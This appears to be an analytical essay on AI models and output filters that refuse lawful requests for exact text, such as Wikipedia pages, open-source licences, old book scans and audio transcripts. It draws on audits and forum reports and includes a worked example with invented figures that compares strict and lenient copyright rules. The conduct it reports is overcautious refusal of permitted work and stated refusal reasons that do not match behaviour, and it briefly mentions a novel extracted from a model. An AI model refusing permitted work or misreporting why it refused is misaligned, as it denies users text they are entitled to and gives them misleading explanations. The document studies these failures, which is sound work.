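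GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests on average, or about 120 pages, and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, or about 37. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These rates include refusals for any reason, and copyright was only occasionally the reason. In 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the page, sometimes with "copyright policies" as a second reason.

Dai and colleagues call the copyright refusals overly cautious because Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its text with attribution. Models don't usually add the attribution, but they could meet that condition with a line crediting Wikipedia.

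Dai and colleagues link refusals that cite legal risk, including defamation as well as copyright, to what legal scholars call collateral censorship. A company that carries other people's speech may suppress lawful material because it could be liable for publishing it but loses little by blocking it. This plausibly explains the company's incentives, but it doesn't establish why a model refused a particular page. Dai and colleagues also don't assume that the models' stated reasons are the real ones. GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused one page, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

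The refusal rates are probably too low. They leave out replies in which the model agreed to repeat a page and then stopped partway or replaced the text with a summary. The researchers also tried most pages only once in each round. When they sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. Auditors therefore need repeated attempts to find wrongful refusals, as they do to find leaks.

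### Labelling requests and replies

Software often detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but those phrases change between models. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. When Xu and colleagues tested copyright notices, they instead told the grading model to count an irrelevant answer as an indirect refusal. An audit of permitted requests should also check that the user received the right text, not an invented one.

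The requests also need correct labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested copyright refusals with a list that includes the first line of *The Great Gatsby*, which is in the public domain in the United States, and "a few lines" from two songs. Under a rule that allows short quotations, refusing these requests would be an error.

### Filters that stop permitted text

Output filters can also block permitted text. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that these errors generally come from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and acknowledges that they also affect some users who aren't trying to copy anything.

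Developers have reported this error with open-source licences. In September 2025, mccoyb described a case in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*. Asked to add the licence to a project, Anthropic's coding tool failed to download the official text, and the filter then blocked its attempt to write the licence directly. The tool succeeded once the user pasted in the text. In May 2026, freedomben reported in *Tell HN* the same error on three projects with a related licence, the AGPL.

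A reader of the first report suspected that the refusal was a deliberate safeguard to keep an unwanted licence out of a company's code. That is possible, but such a safeguard should also have blocked the pasted version.

Google's recitation check has stopped much older text. *New RECITATION false positives in public domain works*, a developer's post, describes using a Gemini 3 model to turn scans of books hundreds of years old into text. The check used to stop one page in 2,000 but had begun to stop one in 50, or about six pages of a 300-page book. Giving the book's title and saying that it was in the public domain made no difference, and 90% of the failed pages failed again on a second attempt.

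A user in *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?* complained that an older Gemini model had stopped while translating a passage linked to the Second Book of Samuel. The user also said they could not get the US Constitution, but gave no details. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website before the recitation check began stopping many of them. The check listed a patent application as the source.

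Some of these refusals may have been correct. A new translation of scripture can match a modern one that is still under copyright, and a government website can host documents that companies wrote. In *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, ChatGPT blocked a user's request for the "Unlimited Blade Works" chant, which comes from a commercial Japanese game. The user called the chant "open-domain" because it was all over Google. The user's complaint about inconsistency was stronger, since someone else received the full text from the same prompt minutes later.

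Forum complaints provide realistic test cases for an audit, such as the GPL, a scanned page from an old book and a passage of scripture, but they can't show how often filters fail.

### Who bears the cost

Wrongful refusals do the most harm when a task depends on exact wording. A teacher who wants a chapter of Dickens for a class can find it elsewhere, but a critic who wants to discuss a poem's last line can't work from a description of it. Translators lose part of a document when a filter cuts off the output halfway. Filters can also block licences and ordinary code that programmers need. One user in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* couldn't get a PHP function for a database.

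A sighted reader can look at the scan when a page is missing from the converted text, but a blind reader who relies on that text loses the page entirely. Deaf people who rely on transcripts have the same problem. In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a developer reported that Gemini repeatedly refused to transcribe a publicly available recording. Another developer, in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, concluded that long runs of sounds such as "na na na" in noisy audio could trigger the recitation check.

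Authors can be refused help with their own work because they have already published it, as Halas found with his own website. The company in *Encountering the finishReason* stated in its prompt that it had the rights to its documents, but this did not help. The wrongful refusal rate could be 1% overall but much higher for authors or translators, so an audit should report the rate for each kind of task.

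### Ten thousand requests under two rules

A strict rule can forbid things that the law allows. If a company bans all quotation from protected works, an auditor who applies that rule will count a refusal to quote one line as correct. To compare two rules, the auditor needs a standard independent of both, such as the law in the user's country.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for exact wording, and the law permits it to fulfill 7,000 of them. Of these, 3,800 ask for public domain or licensed works, 2,000 concern text the user supplied, and 1,200 ask for short quotations from protected works. The other 3,000 ask for too much of a protected work.

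The strict rule bans all quotation from protected works and requires the model to decline if it is unsure whether a work is protected. The lenient rule allows short quotations and requires the model to answer unless it has good reason to think the work is protected. All the results below are invented.

| Rule | Leaks, out of 3,000 | Lawful requests refused, out of 7,000 | Requests handled correctly |
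|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 15 (0.5%) | 1,400 (20%) | 8,585 |
| Lenient | 120 (4%) | 140 (2%) | 9,740 |

An audit that counted only leaks would rank a policy of refusing everything first and the lenient rule last. Of the strict rule's 1,400 refusals, 1,200 are of requests for short quotations, which the rule bans. Better training can reduce the other 200, but the 1,200 will remain unless the rule is changed.

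The choice depends on how much worse a leak is than refusing a lawful request. If a leak is w times as bad, the total cost is

cost = w × leaks + lawful requests refused

The strict rule costs 15w + 1,400 and the lenient rule costs 120w + 140. They are equal when

105w = 1,260, so w = 12

If a leak is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the lenient rule is better, with a weighted error total of 740 against 1,475 for the strict rule. If a leak is 50 times as bad, the strict rule is better, with a total of 2,150 against 6,140. Refusing everything beats the strict rule only if a leak is more than about 373 times as bad.

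Which rule is better also depends on the mix of requests. If the law permitted 9,000 of the 10,000 requests and the error rates stayed the same, the strict rule would be better only if w were above 46. A service for historians therefore has more reason to be lenient than one whose users mostly ask for recent songs.

A single weight is a simplification, because leaking a whole chapter is worse than exceeding a quotation limit by five words. Leaks of private or hazardous text need separate weights.

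### Whether strictness is worth it

The company that chooses the rule usually has more to lose from leaks than from wrongful refusals. A copyright owner can sue if a model reproduces a song's lyrics, while a user who is refused a poem rarely has a legal claim. The timing of Anthropic's ban on quoting lyrics, which Willison connected to a new lawsuit, fits this incentive.

Contracts can give companies more reason to test for copied text than for wrongful refusals. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions for defending customers of its Azure OpenAI service against copyright claims. For open-ended text generation, customers must set the filter for protected text to block matches. They must also test whether the system outputs other people's content and keep the results. Microsoft doesn't require them to test whether the filter also blocks permitted text.

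Users also have a harder time talking a model out of strict rules, because they can claim fewer exceptions. And if a chatbot refuses to reproduce *A Tale of Two Cities*, the user can download it free from Project Gutenberg.

That last argument works for someone who only wants to read the book, but not for someone who needs a scan converted, a passage translated or a transcript made, because the finished text may not exist anywhere else. Strict rules also have less effect on determined users, as the extraction of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. They still stop plain requests, including lawful ones.

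Refusing to reproduce a text that is clearly in the public domain gives a company no legal protection, because nobody could have sued over the answer. Strictness helps when a work's status is uncertain, but a company can reduce that uncertainty by checking. Liu, Sun and colleagues built a program that, like CopyGuard, looks up a work's status on the web. It raised refusal rates for protected books to at least 92% in all five commercial models they tested, and in a case study, it caused no additional refusals for public domain works.

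*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found that AI agents chose copyrighted images for commercial projects even when public domain ones were available. A lookup could also help with that error.

A company can also be strict about some requests and lenient about others. Suppose a third rule allowed short quotations but still required the model to decline requests for works of uncertain status. Suppose also that, in the example above, this rule led to 40 leaks and 200 refusals of lawful requests. It would do less harm overall than the strict rule unless a leak were more than 48 times as bad as a refusal, and less than the lenient rule if a leak were at least as bad as a refusal.
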